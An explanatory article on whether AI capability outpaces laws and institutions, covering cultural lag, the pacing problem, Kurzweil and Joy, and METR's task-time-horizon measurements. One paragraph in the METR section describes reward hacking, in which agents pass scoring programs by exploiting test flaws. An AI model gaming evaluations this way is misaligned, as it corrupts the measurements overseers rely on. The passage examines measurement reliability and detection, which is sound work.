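# Will AI progress outpace social institutions? The evidence behind hopeful and fearful forecasts

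## The claim that technology outruns institutions

Social institutions are the lasting bodies and rules through which a society acts, such as legislatures, courts, regulators, professions, schools and labour markets. People have claimed for about a century that technology changes faster than these institutions can respond. Today they make the claim mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that it improves exponentially while laws, agencies and professions adapt slowly, so the gap keeps growing. Both hopeful and fearful forecasts rely on this claim. People who fear AI may expect dangerous systems to spread everywhere before any regulator understands them, while people with great hopes for it may expect permit requirements to delay cures and cheap services.

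The claim compares the speed of technology with the speed of institutions. If a technology improves exponentially, meaning by a constant factor in each equal period, the natural measure of its speed is the doubling time. An institution's speed is harder to define. The most useful measure is probably the institutional lag, the time between a technical change and the institution's working response to it.

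### The arithmetic of a lag

Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every six months and that a legislature takes 36 months to turn a draft into a law in force. Both figures are plausible. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has measured doubling times of months for the length of task an AI agent can complete, and the European Union took a little over three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force. Under these assumptions, capability doubles six times before the law is in force, reaching 2^6 = 64 times its level when the law was drafted.

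Now suppose the drafters had looked at the first half-year and expected the same gain to repeat. Capability rose from 1 to 2, so they would add 1 for each of the five remaining half-years and forecast 7. That is too low by a factor of nine, and they could not have detected the error from the first six months, because both paths reach 2 at that point.

For an institutional lag L and a doubling time D, in the same units, the general formula is 2^(L/D). The linear expectation is 1 + L/D. Small changes in either speed matter a great deal because they sit in the exponent:

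| Institutional lag | Doubling every 24 months | Every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 36 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 60 months | 5.7 times | 32 times | 1,024 times | about 1 million times |

Halving the lag reduces the ratio to its square root, so capability would grow 8-fold during an 18-month lag, compared with 64-fold during a 36-month lag. Doubling the doubling time has the same effect, so a faster legislature and a slower technology are interchangeable in this formula.

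If capability has a fixed doubling time and rules trail it by a fixed lag, the absolute gap between them grows but their ratio stays constant. Capability at time t is C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/D), where D is the doubling time. Rules that lag by L months fit the capability of L months earlier, C(t − L), so the ratio of current capability to the capability the rules fit is 2^(L/D) at every date. Suppose capability starts at 1 and doubles every six months, and a regulator revises its rules every month but always works from information 36 months old. At month 36, capability is 64 and the rules fit a capability of 1. Six months later the figures are 128 and 2, and six months after that they are 256 and 4. The absolute gap doubles from 63 to 126 to 252, while the ratio stays at 64. The ratio rises only if growth speeds up or institutions slow down. It would reach 512 if the doubling time fell to four months,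 or 256 if the lag stretched to 48 months.

Which of the two gaps matters depends on the problem. The absolute gap matters when harm grows with the amount of ungoverned activity, as it might with automated fraud. The ratio seems the better guide when a law's categories may no longer describe the thing it governs.

Real legislation also changes in jumps. If AI capability doubles every six months, a law drafted at month 0 that takes effect at month 36 faces 64 times the capability its drafters knew. If the legislature begins a revision that day and the revision takes effect at month 72, the old law faces 4,096 times the original capability just before it is replaced. The ratio of current capability to what the drafters knew then drops back to 64 and starts climbing again. A snapshot from late in such a cycle can look like a runaway process even when the ratio has no long-run trend.

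Taken literally, the most common version of the claim implies that the lag keeps growing. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), a preprint on AI governance, describes AI development as accelerating exponentially while oversight and moral judgment "remain bound to linear processes". If a technology and an institution both start at 1, and every six months the technology doubles while the institution adds one unit, the institution reaches 7 at month 36. The technology passed that level at about month 17, so the institution is 19 months behind. At month 72 the institution reaches 13, which the technology passed at about month 22, so it is 50 months behind. The preprint takes the contrast as a starting point, but it is doubtful as a general description of legislatures, because a parliament that needs three years for one AI bill will not need six for the next merely because the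 technology has advanced.

The 64 is the growth in one particular measure of the technology, and neither the danger nor the mismatch with existing rules necessarily grows by the same factor. A statute against fraud applies whatever tool the fraudster used, while one that names a technical threshold may be out of date within a year. The formula gives only how far the technology has advanced, so someone has to judge case by case how badly the old rule fits.

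### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn first set out the idea systematically in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He distinguished material culture (houses, factories, machines, raw materials) from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and forms of organisation people use to adjust to material things. Material conditions usually change first, and adaptive culture follows after a delay, which Ogburn called cultural lag. During the lag, people still live under rules that suited the old conditions better than the new ones.

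Unlike many later writers, Ogburn tried to measure a lag in years. His main case was compensation for accidents at work in the United States. When people worked on farms and with hand tools, accidents were few, and the common law of negligence, under which the injured person sued whoever was at fault, worked tolerably well. Machine industry multiplied the accidents, and from about 1840 the courts gave employers three defences, any of which could defeat a claim: the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the accident, or a fellow worker had caused it. Workmen's compensation laws removed the need to sue by paying the injured more or less automatically, but no American state had one in force before 1910.

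Judging by the growth of iron, coal, railways and towns, Ogburn estimated that the need arose between 1850 and 1870. He dated the response to about 1915, a lag of about half a century. To estimate the deaths during this lag, he applied a rate of one per thousand, calculated from 1913 figures, to the 3.5 million men who worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. This gives 3,500 deaths that year. On the same assumption, some 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

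The end of this lag is much easier to date than its beginning, because deciding when a law should have come is partly a moral judgment and Ogburn had no accident statistics for the early decades. The case also shows that technology alone does not determine how long a lag lasts. American states acted quickly once they began. Five had laws in force by the start of 1912, and 42 of the 48 had them by the start of 1922. Germany and Austria had passed such laws in the 1880s. Their factories were not thirty years ahead of American ones, so much of the American delay must have come from American institutions, including the courts that struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York.

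The sociologist William Ogburn expected the problem to get worse. According to the Society for the History of Technology's profile *William Fielding Ogburn*, he theorized that inventions accumulate roughly exponentially because each new element adds to the number of possible combinations. If material change keeps accelerating, unfinished adjustments pile up, and Ogburn thought enough of them might lead to revolution. He allowed that institutions could in principle adapt in advance, but only with a very high degree of planning and prediction.

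Half a century later, the writer Alvin Toffler moved the argument from laws to people. In *Future Shock* (1970), he described the distress of individuals who meet too much change in too short a time, and argued that the rate of change has effects apart from its direction. Ogburn had worried about parts of society changing at different speeds. Toffler added that people can adapt only so fast, so change might exhaust them even if laws kept up perfectly. This is plausible, but human limits are much harder to quantify than the date of a statute.

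Both writers suggested that institutions are too slow and that the solution is to speed them up. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge showed why speed might not be enough, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then firms have invested, users have built habits, and other technologies depend on this one.

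Collingridge's dilemma lengthens the lag, because legislators can respond only once somebody can see what is wrong. If harms take a year to become visible and the law then takes three, the lag is 48 months, and anything that doubles every six months grows 256-fold in that time. A government can cut out the first year only by acting on guesses. Collingridge did not think control was hopeless, and he proposed remedies such as keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge, capital-intensive ones, and choosing designs that still work when somebody has made a mistake. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. The remedies don't shorten the lag, but they make a late correction easier, which is easy to overlook if one thinks only in terms of a race.

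Gary Marchant, an American law professor, made the legal version of this claim in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that emerging technologies were developing ever faster while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down, a mismatch legal scholars call the pacing problem. As a result, he said, outdated frameworks govern some problems and others have no meaningful oversight at all. Andrew Askland summarises Marchant's evidence in the introduction to the book containing the chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert. On the technical side, Marchant points to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and to similar regularities in DNA sequencing and brain scanning. On the legal side, he holds that legislatures, agencies and courts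 have all become slower in recent decades.

Moore's law describes exponential growth with a roughly fixed doubling time, and such growth against a fixed lag leaves the ratio in the formula unchanged. If "growing gap" means a growing ratio, then the claim about the technologies Marchant lists does not establish it, and the argument depends on the legal system slowing down. Peter French, in the book's foreword, goes further and warns that the lag will itself grow exponentially if society allows it to increase, but he offers no measurement to support this.

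One of Marchant's examples also suggests that bad drafting explains some apparent cases of slowness. The US Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. This problem could have arisen without any fast-moving technology. Marchant's proposed remedies mostly aim at this kind of rigidity: expiry dates in statutes, compulsory periodic reviews, quicker rule-making, specialised courts, and rules that state principles instead of detailed prescriptions.

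Askland argues that the law should try to keep pace with research rather than wait until a product nears the market. Waiting would save effort, since most research never produces anything that needs governing. But he expects officials who have followed a technology from early on to judge it better and delay it less when it arrives. He also argues that technologies tend to become "locked in", so that better alternatives are already closed off by the time a late law is passed. This second argument is Collingridge's point again, and its strength depends on how strong the lock-in is in the particular case.

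### Kurzweil and Joy

Around 2000, two American technologists assumed that technology was accelerating but drew opposite conclusions. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil blamed most bad long-range forecasts on what he called the "intuitive linear" view. People expect the recent pace of progress to continue, he argued, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He preferred the "historical exponential" view, in which the rate of progress doubles about every decade. On that view, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

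That figure results if progress in the century's ten decades runs at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the starting rate, which adds up to 20,460 years. This overstates the total a little, because the first decade already gets the doubled rate. A smooth doubling that begins at the rate of 2001 gives about 14,800 years. The difference hardly matters to his argument. A much bigger problem is that no one can measure "a year of progress" for technology as a whole.

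The claim very nearly holds for computing. Kurzweil plotted the calculating speed that $1,000 would buy in 49 twentieth-century machines and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. A shrinking doubling time is one of the two conditions under which the ratio widens. If a law always took three years to pass, the speed that $1,000 bought would have doubled while it was being passed in the first period, grown 2.8 times in the second, and grown eightfold at the 2001 rate.

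He explained the pattern with a small model in which computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. The result is exponential growth, or even faster growth if spending on computing also rises exponentially. The model depends heavily on its first assumption. If ideas get harder to turn into gains, so that computing power rises only with the square root of knowledge, the same feedback loop produces linear growth under constant spending. The loop therefore guarantees exponential growth only if the returns to each round of improvement hold up.

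Critics' main objection is that single technologies follow S-curves, growing slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off as they approach a ceiling. Far below its ceiling, an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so the ceiling is easy to miss. For example, a quantity on a standard (logistic) S-curve with an early doubling time of six months will grow 39-fold in the next 36 months if it now stands at 1% of its ceiling, but less than ninefold if it stands at 10%. Without a ceiling, it would grow 64-fold.

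Kurzweil accepted that growth from any one method of computing levels off, but denied that growth in computing as a whole does. He wrote that Moore's law was an S-curve that would end by 2019 at the latest, and that integrated circuits were the fifth method to provide exponential growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each method had taken over as the one before it ran out, and a chain of S-curves can trace an exponential. His argument fits the history of computing well, but as a forecast it generalizes from four transitions, which don't guarantee that the next method will be ready on time. A ten-year gap between methods would barely show on a chart of the century, yet it would give regulators ample time to catch up.

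Kurzweil extended the pattern much further, from the first cells through the wheel to the World Wide Web, but his choice of milestones is open to criticism. There is no fixed definition of a single "paradigm shift", and people remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, so a list compiled today will cluster towards the present even if the true rate of change was constant. The 49 computers are less exposed to this problem because each has a measured speed, though Kurzweil chose them for being famous. The distinction matters because his boldest conclusions draw on the longer pattern as well as the computing data. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which treats his forecasts critically, notes that he has repeatedly predicted an AI able to do everything a human can by 2029 and, by 2045, the "Singularity", a merger of human and machine intelligence that he regards as inevitable.

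Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day by 2030, which implies a doubling every 18 months. Until recently he had thought that Moore's law might run into physical limits in about 2010. He changed his mind because he expected molecular electronics, circuits made of single molecules, to take over and continue the trend. In effect he had accepted the argument from successive S-curves. Molecular electronics did not replace silicon in that decade, but the trend continued because manufacturers found ways to keep improving silicon chips.

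Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a self-copying organism or machine can spread from a single accident. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and large state laboratories, whereas the new technologies would need little more than knowledge, and companies were developing them for profit. Institutions had not begun to respond, and humanity, he wrote, was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". He proposed relinquishment, which meant stopping development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

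Kurzweil and Joy disagreed less about the facts than their reputations suggest. Kurzweil rejected relinquishment but reported that on panels he usually ended up defending Joy's view that the feared technologies were feasible. He even wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control". His optimism was limited too, as Joy quotes his estimate that humanity has "a better than even chance of making it through". They disagreed about what the loss of control would mean, which measurements of doubling times could not have settled. Kurzweil conceded that unenhanced humans could not keep up, but he expected people to merge with their machines, so that humans would accelerate too and the resulting civilisation would still be human. Joy thought that humanity might well be lost on this path.

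A third position was that the hopeful and the fearful make the same mistake. In a reply to Joy's essay, Brown and Duguid recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a small nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse, neither of which happened. The example counts against predicting a society's future directly from what a technology can do, because costs, utilities, regulators and public opinion also influenced whether homes got reactors. It does not refute Joy, since a danger that has not struck yet may still strike.

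### Three questions behind the outlook

The ratio 2^(L/D) would be the same for a technology that poisons people as for one that cures them. Its implications for the future depend on the answers to three further questions.

The effect of slow institutions depends partly on whether people can use a technology before the institutions act. In Ogburn's case, the missing institution would have protected workers and their families, who suffered without it. When a new product needs official approval before anyone may use it, delay deprives the people it would have helped and spares the people it would have injured. Ryan Long, in *AI v. the Law*, a short post for a Stanford law centre, observes that some people welcome the law's failure to keep up with AI because it spares them rules captured by the industry, while others think the gaps will erode the rule of law.

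The history of workmen's compensation gives some hope that institutions can speed up, since Germany acted decades before the United States and the American states moved fast once they had started. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1982 that judges should be able to revise outdated statutes without waiting for the legislature, but Marchant and colleagues include Askland's doubt that many people would accept judges with so much power. The objection applies widely, because much of the time an institution takes to make a rule goes into hearing the people it will affect, and a faster procedure may mean hearing fewer of them. If doubling times keep shrinking, lags would also have to keep shrinking in proportion to hold the ratio constant, and no legislature could do that indefinitely.

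Joy's best precedent for slowing a technology was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to the international convention of 1972. The United States had concluded that such weapons would be hard to invent but easy to copy, so developing them would only arm its enemies. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and kept running a large secret weapons programme. Joy himself expected verification to be harder for the newer technologies, because they do not divide cleanly into military and commercial uses, and inspectors would have to examine companies' private affairs on an unprecedented scale. He thought the problem was difficult but solvable, provided that scientists and engineers were willing to report violations at high personal cost.

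## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete

The doubling time D in the formula 2^(L/D) has to come from measurements of AI, unlike the lag L, which comes from the record of a legislature or an agency. The best-known measurements are the estimates of AI models' time horizons that METR has published since March 2025. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An AI agent here is a language model in a program that lets it run commands on a computer.

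METR's chart of horizons against release dates became famous well outside the field. *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes researchers, engineers and business people constantly reposting it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. People who say that AI improves exponentially often have this chart in mind.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

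*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a set of 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single decisions that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 are problems in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take between one minute and about 30 hours. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia might take one minute, for example, while writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rule, takes 56 minutes. The last seven are research engineering problems that take about eight hours each.

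METR then timed people on most of the tasks, in attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. For the longer tasks it hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and paid bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task counts as one hour long.

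Next, each AI agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six under METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that describes its current procedure. A program scores every run as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. With natural logarithms, the curve crosses 80% at t = h × 4^(−1/β).

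Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures imply a slope, β, of about 1, which means the odds of success are about equal to the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. The odds are therefore about 59 to 4 on a four-minute task, a success rate of 94%, and 59 to 480 on an eight-hour task, a success rate of 11%.

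The curve doesn't show how unevenly models perform on tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent works without help, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

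Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. Frontier models are those among the most capable general-purpose models when they were released. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### Seven months, then four, then 3.6

For models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at a 50% success rate doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They obtained the interval by redrawing the tasks and runs at random 10,000 times and repeating the calculation. Horizons at an 80% success rate were about one-fifth as long but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 213 days.

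METR also compared the exponential curve with a linear one and with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit), and the other two fitted poorly. With only 11 frontier models, METR did not trust curves with more parameters. It has also declined to fit an S-curve, because the data show no sign of a slowdown and tiny changes in them would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The comparison is therefore good evidence against linear growth in task length, but it cannot rule out a later ceiling.

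In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. On March 3 METR corrected a mistake that had affected the published horizons. The mistake was in the regularisation, a part of the curve-fitting that pulls extreme estimates towards moderate ones. Press summaries of the chart have continued to give a doubling time of about four months.

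By then the tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the update's main figures from the news site The Information: the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

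| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time (confidence interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days (171–249) | 3.3 times (2.8–4.4) |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 7 times (4.8–10.6) |
| November 2026 | up to GPT-6 Astra | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

If a law takes 36 months, the horizon would grow about 36-fold in that time at the first of these speeds, 330-fold at the second and 1,000-fold at the third.

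Part of the change in the table comes from the choice of tasks, so the table is not enough to establish the steady acceleration that would keep the ratio between technology and rules growing. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old set of tasks and 131 days on the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

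Some of the acceleration is probably real, because newer models show faster growth on both sets of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for all models since 2019 and 109 days for those since 2024. On the new tasks, it was 89 days for models since 2024, but the estimate reported in November was longer, at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. These estimates fit a single speed-up around 2024 at least as well as a doubling time that keeps shrinking. They come from different tasks and few models, so neither interpretation is certain.

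### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

METR has the least human timing data for the longest tasks, which now matter most. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had valid human times for only five of them, because timing a skilled professional for several days is expensive and many give up. It relied on estimates for the other 26, so the top of the chart depends heavily on judgments of how long a job would take.

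When the tasks are also too easy, the uncertainty becomes very large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR researcher (Cotra, 2026), gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, its horizon could be just beyond the longest tasks or far beyond them, and the data provide little evidence for either. In May 2026, METR added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The longer tasks in the November update were meant to raise this limit.

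Forecasts based on METR's trend are less sensitive to errors in the level of the horizon than to errors in its doubling time. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the slope of the trend stays the same. Kwa and colleagues use OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, as an example. At their long-run rate, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would follow 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the measured horizon would delay that date by only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

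*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, supports this. METR had treated the time people take on each task as exactly known and ignored failed human attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

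The same analysis identifies one bias that could affect the slope, though outsiders lack the data to test it. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks. Recent models would have longer horizons than the chart shows, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

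Undetected cheating by the agents, by contrast, inflates the measured horizon. In reward hacking, an agent gets a pass from the scoring program without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for signs of this in the runs, has several people review the suspicious ones, and rescores them where necessary. Suppose an agent honestly solves 40% of the tasks of a certain length and cheats its way through another 15%. If reviewers miss the cheating, its measured odds of success on those tasks rise from 0.67 to 1.22, and with a slope of 1 the horizon they imply becomes 1.8 times as long. Missing a constant share of cheating would raise the whole trend line without changing its steepness much, but if newer models cheat more cleverly than older ones and reviewers miss more of it, the line becomes too steep.

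### Tidy tasks and real work

All the original tasks have a clear goal and a score that a computer can calculate. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work messier, such as a changing environment, a scarce resource, or an early mistake that nobody can undo, and gave each of the longer tasks one point for every feature it had. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length alone would predict. Yet agents improved at about the same pace on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with success at tasks under an hour rising by some 40 percentage points in both. This is some evidence that the trend also holds for messier work, but even the messier half was tidy compared with office work.

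How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the code. METR tested some models on real problems from its own code, one of which was to add simple comments to ten files. An employee who knew the code took under five minutes and a hired contractor took 93 minutes, while the AI agents failed in all of about 30 attempts. Across the problems METR could compare, contractors were between 5 and 18 times slower than employees, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

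Progress on work that calls for judgment is even harder to measure as a time horizon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of such work from the November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. But a doubling time can't be calculated from ratings like these. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

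The sharpest criticism of METR's chart uses data from inside the AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's work with the horizons that METR's trend would imply. Naam derives the implied horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. For September 2026, this gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The central estimates are about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the implied horizon is 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam uses the same models on both sides of the comparison, the gaps are 33-fold and 41-fold.

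Gaps this large mean nobody should claim that AI can do a day's work of every kind, but they don't by themselves refute the trend. Naam tests an extrapolation from another index, not horizons that METR measured. Context may also explain much of the gap. If the companies timed tasks by how long their own experienced staff would need, a gap of 5 to 18 times would be unsurprising given METR's experience with contractors. A constant gap, however wide, also wouldn't change the doubling time. The more serious criticism is that the gap grew between June and October 2026, when OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly than the extrapolation predicts. Four months is a short period, but if the pattern lasts, the doubling time is longer for real work than for tests, and a lag calculated from METR's figures would overstate how far the technology has advanced in practice.

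### How the unit determines the shape

Even a perfect measurement of the time horizon, h, would not settle whether AI itself improves exponentially. In METR's formula, the agent's ability appears only as log h, which rises by the same amount each time h doubles. If h doubles at regular intervals, growth is therefore exponential when measured in hours and linear when measured in doublings.

The percentage of tasks solved produces yet another shape. The table follows an agent whose horizon doubles six times, assuming a slope of 1 in METR's formula:

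| Doublings so far | 50% horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 33% |
| 2 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 3 | 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 | 4 hours | 80% |
| 5 | 8 hours | 89% |
| 6 | 16 hours | 94% |

If the agent is given only one-hour tasks, its progress appears to level off after the fourth doubling. In the middle column, progress appears to accelerate sharply. Measured in hours, the increase from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) was larger than all previous AI progress combined, though it took only two and a half months.

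The spacing of the tasks is another reason for caution. METR's original tasks range from one second to about 30 hours, or roughly 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly across those doublings, an agent that solved an extra 6% of them every half-year would double its time horizon every half-year. Steady gains in the number of tasks solved would then appear as exponential growth in the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues reweighted the tasks to imitate other distributions and found the trend largely unchanged, but the problem remains because the result is still measured in hours.

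There is some reason to prefer hours as the measure. The time a task takes a human predicts quite well how hard it is for AI, with a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithm of that time and the models' average success rate. Hours can also be converted into wages, and in the original study more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have earned. But a horizon ten times as long does not mean that AI can do ten times as much work. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent with a one-hour horizon could already attempt them all. A longer horizon matters for jobs that people cannot split up, such as tracking down a series of faults that each appear only after someone fixes the one before.

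Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether equal multiples of human time correspond to equal steps in difficulty. The two statisticians reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time in the formula with a flexible curve, fitted to the data, for how difficulty for AI rises with human time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

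One possible cause is that the time people take on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes reflects overhead more than difficulty. When METR's staff watched recordings of people doing such tasks, they found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

This finding may explain part of the apparent speed-up, because models crossed the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, when modest improvements could have raised their horizons quickly. It cannot explain all of the speed-up. On the January tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 3.7 months, all beyond the flat stretch. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so this is only a rough check. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown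 exponentially, only that every doubling means the same thing.

Epoch's index also measures AI progress, but without using the time humans take to complete tasks. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, from the scores of many models on many tests, using a formula much like METR's. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then 150 after changing the scale, so twice the score doesn't mean twice the capability. The index has risen over time in a roughly straight line, which became about twice as steep in early 2024.

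Progress on Epoch's index sped up at about the same time as on METR's measure, which makes it less likely that the choice of software tasks alone created the speed-up. But the two measures are not fully independent. People design tests for the models available at the time, and a change in how they did so around 2024 could have made progress appear to speed up on both. Companies also use such indices. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the company's faster progress on an internal version of Epoch's index.

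### Steady gains from exponentially growing compute

The amount of calculation used to train a model, its training compute, helps to explain how progress can be steady and exponential at once. Researchers have found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as training compute grows. They call such regularities scaling laws, and a common form is

L = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the error, C is the training compute, E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants estimated from experiments. Suppose, purely for illustration, that b is 0.1. Ten times the compute then leaves 79% of the removable error, and a thousand times leaves half. Each further halving needs another thousandfold increase. If developers want the same proportional improvement every year, they must multiply their compute by the same factor every year.

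Using Epoch's data, Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025 that the compute behind the leading language models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2 in 2019, or about 4.5-fold a year. They also cite a broader estimate that compute doubles every 6 to 10 months. Task horizons grew 3.3-fold a year over the same six years, so a tenfold increase in compute went together with a horizon only about six times as long. The exponential rise in horizons over time required an exponential rise in developers' inputs.

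Since 2023, horizons have grown about sevenfold a year. Unless growth in compute sped up by a similar amount, developers must have been getting more out of each unit. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and better algorithms make each unit worth twice as much, effective compute grows ninefold. Kwa and colleagues suggest that some of the recent speedup came from training models by trial and error to carry out long series of actions. They think this is more likely to raise the growth rate than lower it, but say it could be a one-time gain, after which growth would slow again.

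Compute may not keep growing at the old pace, because each step costs a multiple of the one before. The pace has already varied. An earlier estimate put the doubling time of training compute at 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, much shorter than later figures. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and investment in better algorithms to make up part of the loss.

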